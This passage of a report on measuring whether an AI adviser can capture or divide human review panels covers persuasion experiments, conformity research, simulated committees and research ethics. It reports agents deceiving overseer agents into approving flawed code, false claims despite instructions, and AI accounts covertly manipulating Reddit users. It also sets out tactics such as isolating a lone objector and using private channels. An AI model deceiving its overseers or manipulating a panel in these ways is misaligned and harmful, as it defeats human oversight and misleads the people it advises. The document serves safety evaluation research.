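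In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. That makes the AI over three times as effective, but the ratio is much less certain than the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be below two or above ten. The AI also had instructions to use a strategy that had worked in earlier research. A stricter comparison would ensure that the canvassers had the same instructions.

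Months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments to rate the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This strengthens the case for having panels confirm important votes after a delay.

All of these conversations were one-to-one, between strangers, and about opinions or small donations. Nobody had a test log to consult or colleagues to ask. The experiments show that an AI can beat trained people at persuading individuals, but they don't show whether the AI or the trained people would capture more panels. They do provide a good model for recruiting and preparing the human arm of a study.

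### What speed and volume might mean for a panel

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its effect dropped by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

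The limited AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unlimited one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that a partner had lied. The researchers limited speed and length at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation.

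Nobody has tested how this advantage carries over to panels, but the published speeds allow a rough inference. Suppose five reviewers and an adviser take strict turns in a shared chat for 30 minutes, and every human message takes 95 seconds. A human adviser gets about three turns and writes 170 words in total. An AI answers at once, so it gets about four turns and writes over 1,100 words. Taking turns removes most of the AI's speed advantage but still lets it write longer messages, so a word limit would restrain it more than a delay would.

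Private conversations could restore the AI's speed advantage. In 30 minutes, one person writing a message every 95 seconds can send each of the five reviewers fewer than four messages. An AI can talk to all five at once. If each reviewer takes two minutes to read and answer a message, the AI can send each of them 15 messages, or about 22,000 words in total. To measure how much of the danger comes from this parallel access, experimenters could compare the AI with a team of five human persuaders who each talk to one reviewer.

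Making more claims also gives a panel more chances to catch a falsehood. Five reviewers with the test log could divide 37 claims between them and check seven or eight each, and one proven falsehood might discredit the rest. The listeners in the one-to-one experiments could not do this. Whether making many claims helps or harms an AI in front of a panel may depend on whether the reviewers have time to check them.

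### How much people can sway a group

Psychologists have measured human influence on groups for decades, mostly using confederates, who pose as ordinary participants but act on the experimenter's instructions. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) had 123 students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of confederates had all named the same wrong line. The students gave the wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for people judging alone. About a quarter of the students never gave the wrong answer.

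The pressure depended more on unanimity than on the size of the majority. Students gave the wrong answer 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two, 31.8 percent against three and 35.1 percent against four, and larger majorities added little. One truthful ally cut errors by about three-quarters. If the ally joined the majority halfway through, students then gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if he left the room with an excuse.

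If Asch's rates applied to votes on the pump software, a lone objector on a five-person panel would give in 35 percent of the time. With two objectors, each would give in about 8 percent of the time, and the one who remained would then face the other four alone. Both would give in only about 6 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because reviewers checking a log are in a different situation from students judging lines. Still, an AI facing a unanimity rule may gain more from winning over one of two objectors than from arguing with the last one.

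The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25 percent. They also cite an earlier analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 percent. On five political questions, which have no correct answer, the share of students who said yes averaged 38 percentage points higher when the confederates had said yes than when they had said no. Intelligence and self-esteem did not clearly predict who conformed, so an organisation could not easily pick reviewers who would resist.

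These rates can't serve as a baseline for a single manipulator, because five or more confederates were working together. They measure what happens after a manipulator has won over everyone else in the group. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about two thirds of the answers students gave under pressure in Asch's experiments were independent, a fact that textbook accounts tend to neglect.

A minority can also influence a group, but less strongly. In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six, each with two confederates who called the slides green. According to *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, a teaching summary, the other members answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time when the confederates did so on all 36 slides, but only 1.25 percent when the confederates did so on 24. Consistency therefore increased the minority's influence, which should give an advantage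 to an AI that can hold the same position indefinitely.

The same experiment shows that an effect can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Only about one answer in 12 was wrong, but *Moscovici et al 1969*, a set of study notes, reports that 32 percent of participants yielded to the minority and that members gave at least four "green" answers in 43.75 percent of groups. A comparison between an AI and a person has to use the same measure for both.

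It is less clear that a minority changes what people privately perceive. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a minority altered the afterimage people saw after looking at a slide, which would be hard to fake. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* describes five attempts to replicate this and attributes the shifts to afterimages that drift as trials go on and to suspicious participants. *Individual and group differences in minority influence*, a thesis, used arguments about tuition fees instead of colours. Four confederates in a group of six had a larger immediate effect on attitudes, while two had a larger effect on a later behavioural response, though the results were mixed overall. An immediate vote could therefore understate a persistent minority's influence.

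### One disruptive member

Research on disruptive colleagues comes closer to division. Coding Horror's *The Bad Apple* describes an experiment by Will Felps in which groups of four students had 45 minutes to make management decisions, with $100 each for the best team. In some groups the fourth member was an actor who played a pessimist, a slacker or a jerk. Coyle's *The Remedy for Bad Apples* (2017) reports that the actor lowered performance by 30 to 40 percent in almost every group. One group did well anyway, which the actor attributed mostly to one calm, friendly member.

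That figure deserves caution because it appears to come from Felps's interviews and talks, and no journal report of the experiment seems to be available. The accounts don't give the number of groups or the spread of their scores, so nobody can calculate a standard effect size. The actor also had to be unpleasant, which lowers a group's performance but doesn't steer it towards any particular decision. A manipulator who wanted to divide a panel would probably try to stay likeable.

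Felps and Terence Mitchell also reviewed about two dozen published studies, according to Live Science's *One 'Bad Apple' Really Can Kill the Company*. In one study of 51 manufacturing teams, those with a disruptive member had more conflict and poorer communication. This comparison can't establish that the disruptive member caused the problems, because a troubled team may also make its members behave badly. The University of Washington's 2007 release *Rotten to the core* adds that teammates can ask a disruptive member to change or can remove them, but only if the teammates have some power; otherwise they become frustrated and defensive. A panel test should therefore let reviewers mute the adviser in at least some panels, with the same rule for the AI and the human.

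### Which experts to recruit

None of these experiments tested people who manipulate groups for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters and canvassers. No study appears to have compared such experts on the same panel task, so the comparison below is inferred from what each occupation involves.

| Expert | Relevant skill | How to verify it | Where the skill fits poorly |
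|---|---|---|---|
| Trial advocate | Persuading a group that must reach a verdict | Mock trials in which all candidates argue the same case | Advocates don't talk to jurors in private |
| Negotiator | Private talks and coalition building | Role-play negotiations with fixed payoffs | The adviser has nothing to trade |
| Facilitator | Managing who speaks and when a group settles | Group tasks with known answers | Facilitators learn to stay neutral |
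| Social engineer | Winning trust under a false pretext | Records of authorised security tests | Most contacts are brief and with one person |
| Hidden-role champion | Turning a voting group against an innocent player | Ratings from many tournament games | Players have little evidence to check |

Social engineers here are security professionals whom companies hire to test whether staff can be tricked into granting access. Their success rate depends partly on how careless the staff are, just as advocates' records depend on the strength of their cases. Reputation is therefore poor evidence of skill unless the candidates have faced the same task.

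A trial advocate looks like the best match for a panel that hears its adviser in one shared chat. If the AI can also talk to reviewers privately, a negotiator or a hidden-role champion may be more dangerous. Experimenters could choose the baseline by inviting all five kinds of expert to a tournament on the pump task.

Panels make such a tournament more expensive, because every trial needs five listeners instead of one, and they make its results noisy. If each candidate advises three panels, someone who captures 40 percent of panels in the long run has a 22 percent chance of capturing none of the three, while someone who captures 20 percent has a 49 percent chance of capturing at least one. Experimenters could choose candidates more accurately with the same number of panels by also scoring how far each reviewer's private rating moved.

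Researchers must then measure the winners again on new panels, because some of them may have won by luck. Suppose 20 experts each advise ten panels, and each has a 30 percent chance of capturing any given panel. The top scorer will capture about 58 percent on average, by chance alone. If that score were the baseline, an AI with a true capture rate between 30 and 58 percent would look weaker than the best expert, even though it is stronger than all 20.

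The number of expert advisers matters as well as the number of panels. If results for panels with the same adviser have a correlation of 0.1, then 60 panels spread evenly over six advisers carry about as much information as 32 independent panels. The same number of panels spread evenly over 20 advisers carries as much as 50 independent panels.

### Giving both sides the same chance

A weak human baseline makes an AI look dangerous when it may only be diligent. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions and any differences between the human and AI versions. Those without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. These rules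 would suit a test on a panel of human judges equally well.

**Incentives and preparation.** The human should earn a large bonus for each panel that adopts the target position, since a language model needs no pay to keep trying. The human also needs time to study the case file, which a model can read in seconds. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and researchers plan experiments, paid 24 experts to read about their field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. If the experimenters refine the AI's instructions on pilot panels, the human should practise on pilot panels too and be told how persuasive each attempt was. The debaters got no such feedback until the coached experiment.

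**Information and channels.** Both advisers need the same log, chat window, facts about the reviewers and private channels. Small details of the software can also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. They recognise that this may have slowed people down. A panel test could let humans paste from notes they had prepared without AI help.

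A short test may overstate the AI's advantage, because an AI that beats a person in one afternoon may not do so over a series of cases. In the quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders but lost about one point with each further question, while the humans' success stayed constant. If that linear trend had continued, the humans would have caught up after about 14 questions. People also agreed with Claude less after they had confidently resisted it, but there was no significant drop of this kind with human persuaders.

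### Laypeople, average experts and the best human

Suppose excess capture is 5 percentage points for laypeople, 15 for the average expert, 25 for the best expert and 20 for the AI. Each of the three human figures is a correct baseline for a different decision.

The comparison with laypeople matters for misuse because an employee with no gift for persuasion could use the AI to capture four times as many panels as they could alone. To measure this directly, experimenters would need to add an arm in which laypeople use the AI as an assistant, since they might ignore its best suggestions or correct its mistakes.

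An organisation that regularly receives trained sales representatives should compare the AI with the average expert. The AI scored 20 points to the average expert's 15, so it is somewhat stronger than the visitors the organisation's procedures were designed for. These scores don't show whether the procedures would still work, but experimenters could test that by running panels with and without them.

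Comparing the AI with the best expert shows whether it has exceeded what people are known to be able to do. Here it hasn't, although few hospitals will ever meet someone that skilled. This baseline also depends on how many people try. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its expert baseline, which would tend to be higher with ten experts. For a fair comparison, the AI should get as many attempts as the humans, or the experimenters should choose the best model and the best person in the same way and compare those two.

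In one-to-one persuasion, choosing a different expert would have made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no consistent differences between individual debaters. Even if they assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 points between debaters, the best of 56 would be only about 1.6 points better than average, well short of the AI's 6.0-point lead. Experts might differ more when advising panels, which also requires judging whom to approach and when to stay silent.

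The most dangerous human may be a trusted colleague rather than a visiting expert. A head of department who has worked with the reviewers for ten years knows whom they respect and what they fear, and they may accept her word without opening the log. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people listeners already know and trust. Experimenters could test this by recruiting intact committees and asking a trusted member of each to argue for the target position. If those members captured more panels than the AI, a baseline of strangers would have underestimated the danger that institutions already face.

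## Can committees of simulated people stand in for human panels?

A full test with live panels can need more than a thousand people, and using skilled human persuaders adds to the expense. Researchers could instead use a simulated committee, a group of language-model agents playing the members of a human panel. Existing simulations behave like human groups in some ways, but they differ in how readily members agree, whom they follow and which arguments persuade them. They therefore can't yet show how often an AI would capture real people.

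### How a simulated committee works

To simulate the pump panel, experimenters write five profiles, each giving a reviewer's occupation, experience and attitude to risk. A separate copy of a language model plays each reviewer. Its instructions contain the profile, the case file and any facts given only to that reviewer, such as the patients' weights. A program selects the next speaker and adds each public message to the text that every copy receives before its next turn. Private messages go only to their recipients.

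The program also asks each copy to vote before and after the discussion, and keeps these votes out of the shared conversation. A sixth agent plays the adviser. It is told to get approval in some runs and to help the panel judge accurately in others. At the end, the program applies the decision rule to the votes.

Simulated committees are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and running them harms nobody. Experimenters can rewind them to see what the same committee would have decided with a different adviser, which is impossible with a live panel. They can save the conversation just before the adviser's first message, then continue it a hundred times with the steering AI and a hundred times with the honest adviser. The difference in approval rates is the AI's effect on that committee. To repeat the experiment exactly, they need a model they can store themselves, because a company may change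 or withdraw a model it hosts.

### Juries that hang and judges who agree

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) simulated the jury from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of stabbing his father. Each agent had a profile giving its juror's occupation, biases, speaking style, main arguments and, in most runs, initial vote. All 12 agents read the same eight pieces of evidence and voted every 12 turns. A run ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row produced no change.

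Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict. Juries played by GPT-4o averaged about one changed vote per run, whatever their instructions. Those played by Llama-4-Scout averaged two, rising to six when jurors were told to weigh all the evidence and not cling to their first instinct. The only verdict, an acquittal, came from a Llama jury whose profiles contained no initial votes.

The film is a poor standard of realism because it shows a rare event. In the student groups that Stasser and Titus studied, three-to-one majorities almost always prevailed. All 12 simulated juries that began with an eleven-to-one split hung, which matches neither the film nor the student groups.

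Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback. Comparing two models can't establish that, because they differ in many other ways. Ersoz also ran each combination of model and instructions only three times. Even if all three runs end in a hung jury, the true rate could be as low as 37 percent (the lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval).

By contrast, in *SAMVAD*, Devadiga, Shetty and Agarwal (2025) had AI lawyers argue five cases before a simulated bench of five Indian judges. The judges reached near-complete agreement within one or two rounds every time, even though they first formed their own views of each case and a verdict needed only about 80 percent of them. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) also found a strong pull towards agreement in 362 debates between copies of a small Llama model. Nobody had told these agents to agree, yet their average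 convergence score was 0.88 after three rounds and slightly higher in debates of seven rounds.

A researcher could therefore make a panel look almost impossible or very easy to capture by changing its profiles and rules. A steering AI that needed a unanimous vote would almost always fail with the film jurors, but with the Indian bench it might only have to influence the first few speakers.

Some simulated juries don't deliberate. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with a range of political views in 500 invented criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each juror decided alone, with and without a statement from the defendant, so the experiment tests one-to-one persuasion.

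The statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Wu notes that this resembles research on real jurors, most of whom keep their first impression of a case. But a simulated juror who reads the case afresh each time has no first impression to keep, so the similar figures may have different causes. The direction of the statement's average effect also varied, with more lenient verdicts from five of the models and harsher ones from the other 15.

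### Adding an agent that steers

The largest experiment with steering agents used pairs rather than committees. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent ask an overseer agent to approve something the rules gave the overseer grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Across three such settings, telling the first agent to persuade the overseer raised the approval rate by about 19 percentage points, and telling it to deceive the overseer raised the rate by about 31.

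In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time. The persuading agent got its preferred slot in 36.3 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent when it was told to negotiate fairly. But 34.9 percent of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting, so the persuading agent's average score hardly changed. Most of these failures occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the other side, because it offered a compromise that the persuading agent rejected. As in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, the result depended on the listener as well as the persuader.

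The steering agents in this experiment had instructions not to invent facts, but 57 percent of their conversations with overseers contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 percent in the baseline. Anyone simulating a panel therefore has to check whether a steering agent followed its instructions. The baseline conversations also ended at the overseer's first decision, while steering agents could keep arguing after a rejection. Some of their extra approvals may come from these extra chances, so an honest adviser in a simulated panel should get as many turns as the steering agent.

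*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tested simulated teams in which a leader had to find the right solution to a problem while an adviser argued for a wrong one. How often the leader gave in depended heavily on the wording of the leader's instructions, the task, and the number, order and names of the agents. If a capture rate changes when the simulated reviewers are renamed, it is poor evidence about real reviewers.

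*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) traces how influence spreads from one persuading agent through a network of others. This is useful for studying how an argument might travel between reviewers. But it only measures influence among simulated agents, and people might pass on different arguments or none at all.

### Comparisons with human groups

Three studies allow a more direct comparison. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected discussions from 697 groups of four people. Each person privately rated a controversial statement from 1 to 6, chatted with the other three one at a time, and rated it again. Language models then simulated the same people, using their demographic details, first ratings, reasons and first public posts.

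To test conformity, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven other group members had all given, and compared the results with published figures for people. The comparison is loose because the models and the people did different tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* gave the same three hidden-profile tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

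| Measure | People | Language models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a unanimous wrong answer | 32% | 13.3% | Soffer and colleagues |
| The same, when the others belong to one's own group | 58% | 16.7% | Soffer and colleagues |
| The same, when the others belong to a different group | 8% | 7.6% | Soffer and colleagues |
| Correct answers with all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% | *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* |
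| Correct answers after discussing a hidden profile | 38.5% | 23.3% | *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* |
| Change in the standard deviation of private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | Chuang and colleagues |

The effects seen in models match those seen in people well in direction but less well in size. Both people and models follow their own group more than outsiders, and both do worse when the facts are scattered among group members. But after discussion, the human groups solved about two thirds as many hidden profiles as fully informed people did, while the GPT-4.1 groups solved only about a third.

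The private opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, also converged more than three times as much as people's, and two other small models converged too much as well. In public posts, the gap was narrower (−0.18 for models against −0.08 for people) and well within the standard errors. In one discussion, a person who distrusted the mainstream news media still did at the end, while the model playing that person changed its rating from 1 to 6. The study that replayed human discussions of a logic puzzle also found that language-model groups overstate consensus.

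Models agree too much in discussion but give in to a wrong majority less often than people do. This may be because they hold on to answers they can work out and yield on matters of opinion, but these experiments did not test that explanation. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) report that newer models still conform. They asked a model the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus, and compared the answers. Experimenters could use this method to measure how strongly a simulated reviewer conforms on a particular case.

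People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to an ally. One truthful ally made Asch's students much less likely to conform. When the majority and the ally both belonged to a model's own group, the ally made almost no difference (conformity was 16.7 percent without the ally and 16.4 percent with it). An ally from a different group raised conformity to 21.4 percent. Tests on a simulated committee could therefore underestimate the effect of keeping a lone dissenter from gaining an ally, because the committee's members may barely respond to a second dissenter.

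Simulations have also failed to reproduce group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already favoured. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tried four changes that theory predicts will increase it. One change, encouraging agents to express their values, led to more discussion, but none clearly increased polarization.

Individual models also misjudge which arguments persuade people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. Only one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. The models, playing the original poster, were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some posters may never have read the unsuccessful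 reply, so even a perfect simulation could make some errors.

The models also erred in different directions. According to the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of the replies and GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 percent. People responded more than models did to new ideas, confident wording and emotional appeals. An AI that learned to steer simulated reviewers might therefore learn techniques that work poorly on people, and experimenters would underestimate the AI.

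### Why simulated members behave differently

If one model plays all five reviewers, they share training and tend to make the same mistakes. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) warns that this can narrow the range of arguments in a simulated debate. Discussion may then spread an error instead of correcting it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that copies of one model debating each other often did worse on hard questions than a single copy working alone.

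Such similarity can badly distort results under a unanimity rule. In the earlier example, where votes had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the AI won over all five reviewers in 2.7 percent of panels. If the votes of simulated reviewers had a correlation of 0.6, it would win over all five in 14 percent. The simulation would overstate the danger about fivefold even if it matched each reviewer's susceptibility exactly.

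Using several different models helps only partly. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. Some models in a mixed committee can also have more influence than others, even though nobody planned it. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok was one of the less accurate of the three and changed its own verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases, but its reasoning changed another model's verdict 324 times.

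Training chatbots to be agreeable may explain some of the excess agreement. Chuang and colleagues found that people tend to move towards the opinion of the person they are talking to, and that the model did this too strongly. Detailed roles may have the opposite effect, because giving a simulated juror a vote, a temperament and a list of arguments in effect instructs it not to change sides.

Smaller choices in the setup can also affect how easily simulated judges are swayed. Asking models to reason before answering halved their conformity in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models resist persuasion more. Models in the ChangeMyView study were harder to persuade when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Experimenters should therefore repeat a simulation with different wording,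 names and speaking orders. If the capture rate varies widely between versions, they should report the range.

### Checking a simulation against human panels

To validate a simulation, experimenters have to run the same cases with people. They could choose six steering AIs, some stronger than others, and give each one 60 human panels and several hundred simulated ones. Another 60 human panels would get an honest adviser. This takes 2,100 people, so it is worthwhile only if the simulation will later replace many human tests.

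**Ordering.** The AIs that capture the most simulated panels should also capture the most human ones. With three AIs, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, but with six AIs, they would match one time in 720. A perfect match shouldn't be required, though, because the human results are noisy. If two AIs truly capture 20 and 30 percent of human panels, an experiment with 60 panels each will put them in the wrong order about one time in ten.

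A simulation can rank AIs correctly and still get the size of their effects wrong. Suppose excess capture for three AIs is 60, 45 and 30 points in the simulation, but 20, 15 and 10 points with people. The simulation has the order right but triples every effect. Dividing by three might correct this, but experimenters would have to show that the same correction works on other cases. Running more simulations would not help, because ten thousand runs can estimate the simulated capture rate to within one percentage point while that rate is still 40 points away from the human one.

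Experimenters should also compare simulated and human panels on how often members vote alike, how many panels deadlock, and how much a second dissenter helps the first. Matching one average isn't enough to show that the panels behave alike. The language models that replayed the trivia game scored about as well as the human teams, but that doesn't show that they relied on the same players for the same reasons.

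The simulation then has to predict results that were not used to build it. Chuang and colleagues offer a good template. They trained models on some of their human discussions, then tested them on 132 new groups and, separately, on 32 new topics. Training reduced the excess agreement, and the change in private spread went from −0.34 to −0.06, slightly smaller than the −0.10 in human groups. The models still made errors in predicting how individuals changed their minds. The groups had no joint decision to make and nobody was trying to steer them, so a simulation that passed this test would still have to be tested for capture.

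Experimenters should test a panel simulation on new cases that aren't about drug pumps, and with at least one new steering AI, because a more capable AI may use arguments that affect people and models differently. They should finalize the profiles and instructions and publish the simulation's predictions before running the human panels.

### What an unvalidated simulation is good for

Even an unrealistic committee can expose faults in an experiment before any people take part. For example, private messages may leak into the shared chat, or the program may count a deadlock as a rejection. The AI may also refuse to steer the committee. When Smith and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to coerce an overseer, it refused in 95 percent of runs. A similar refusal in a live test would waste hundreds of people's time.

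Simulations can also help screen cases. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning*, GPT-4.1 wrote 200 hidden profiles, and only 57 passed automatic checks that agents could solve them when given all the facts but not when given only their own share. A small group of people should then try the cases that pass, since GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and so might let through cases that are too hard for people.

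An unvalidated simulation can't provide a human capture rate, and a low simulated rate is no reason to call an AI safe. Such a simulation also can't show which of two AIs is more dangerous to people, or whether requiring unanimity protects a panel better than majority rule, because both answers depend on how members influence each other. But when an organisation's overseers are themselves language models, a committee of the same models with the same instructions tests them directly, and no human panel is needed for comparison.

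## What may researchers do to the people taking part?

Misleading a simulated committee harms nobody, but simulations can't yet replace human panels, so some experiments have to mislead people. If experimenters tell five reviewers beforehand that the AI will argue for unsafe pump software and try to isolate anyone who objects, the reviewers will be on their guard, and the test will show only how people treat a known opponent. If the experimenters tell them nothing, the reviewers can't give informed consent.

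Researchers who study one-to-one persuasion usually tell participants part of the truth. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, every participant gave informed consent, but nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. Participants in the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* read about its purpose, procedures and risks before they agreed to take part, and learned afterwards who had tried to persuade them and which answers were correct.

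A general warning doesn't seem to stop researchers from measuring an AI's influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. In the first of the four experiments, the AI still raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone received the warning, so the experiments can't show how much larger the effect would have been without it.

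### What research codes allow

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as feasible, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

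The rule about distress has no exception for valuable research. If a pilot showed that reviewers often become severely distressed when the AI isolates them, the experimenters could not keep hiding that risk from new participants, no matter how much the results might help protect hospitals.

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs research that participating agencies conduct or fund. It therefore may not apply to an experiment that an AI company pays for itself, unless the company or a university partner has agreed to follow it.

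The Common Rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions" from full review by an ethics board. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* defines these as brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game.

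If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only to people who authorise this in advance. In the Social Security Administration's version, researchers must first tell them that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, reasons in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that a board's review is likely to add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed beforehand.

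An hour-long capture test with fictional pump software might qualify as exempt. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's review committee judged the conspiracy experiments exempt, although the AI in them told people falsehoods. A division test is less likely to qualify, because experimenters who intend to turn four reviewers against a fifth have good reason to expect that she will find it embarrassing.

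A study that doesn't qualify can still go ahead after full review, and the board can even waive consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions for a waiver:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
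- Participants receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The current rule adds a condition about identifiable data. A panel test would probably fail the third condition, because the persuasion experiments show that researchers can obtain consent and still measure a large effect.

### Harms within a group

Members of a divided panel may leave with a lower opinion of each other, and those who are colleagues will still have to work together. Someone who argues with an AI alone can forget about it afterward without having damaged a relationship with another participant.

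In the best-known experiment on dividing people, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. The boys didn't know they were in an experiment or that the camp staff were researchers. The staff kept two groups apart for about a week and then had them compete for prizes. The groups soon traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not end the hostility, but it eased when the staff set problems the groups had to solve together, such as a broken water supply.

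Critics object that the boys could not consent, and that the adults responsible for their safety were stirring up the conflict. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry also describes an earlier, failed attempt by Sherif in 1953. Those boys had made friends before the staff split them up. Their friendships survived the staff's provocations, and they came to suspect the adults. Perry traced former campers decades later and found that some had never known they were research subjects.

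If experimenters encourage a quarrel, a division test partly measures their own skill, so the AI steering the group has to divide it without their help. The failed attempt at the 1953 camp suggests that people who already like each other are harder to divide. If so, panels of strangers would be a poor guide to how easily an AI could divide an established committee.

Harm to a panel may fall mostly on one member. In the pump example, the AI has the most reason to isolate the reviewer who noticed the pattern in the patients' weights, so she could be harmed for being right. Safety checks should therefore measure harm to the worst-affected member rather than the panel's average.

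Leaving a study is also harder in a group. Sen and colleagues list the right to withdraw at any time without penalty among the protections social researchers could adopt from medicine. But if one reviewer leaving would end the session and cost the other four their bonus, she may stay for their sake. Experimenters can remove most of this pressure by promising to pay everyone in full even if someone leaves.

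Letting participants withdraw their data raises a similar problem. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing, about 23 percent of five-person panels (1 − 0.95^5) will lose at least one member's data. People who feel foolish about having believed the AI may be the most likely to withdraw, which would lower the measured capture rate. The consent form could ask whether the experimenters may still count a panel's final vote after deleting one member's messages and ratings. An ethics board would have to decide whether that respects the member's right to withdraw.

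### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI-run accounts join debates on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. According to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose the most promising one, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from old posts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had consented.

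The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defended the study by arguing that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell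 University asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating with bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. A loss of trust would also harm users who never spoke to an AI account.

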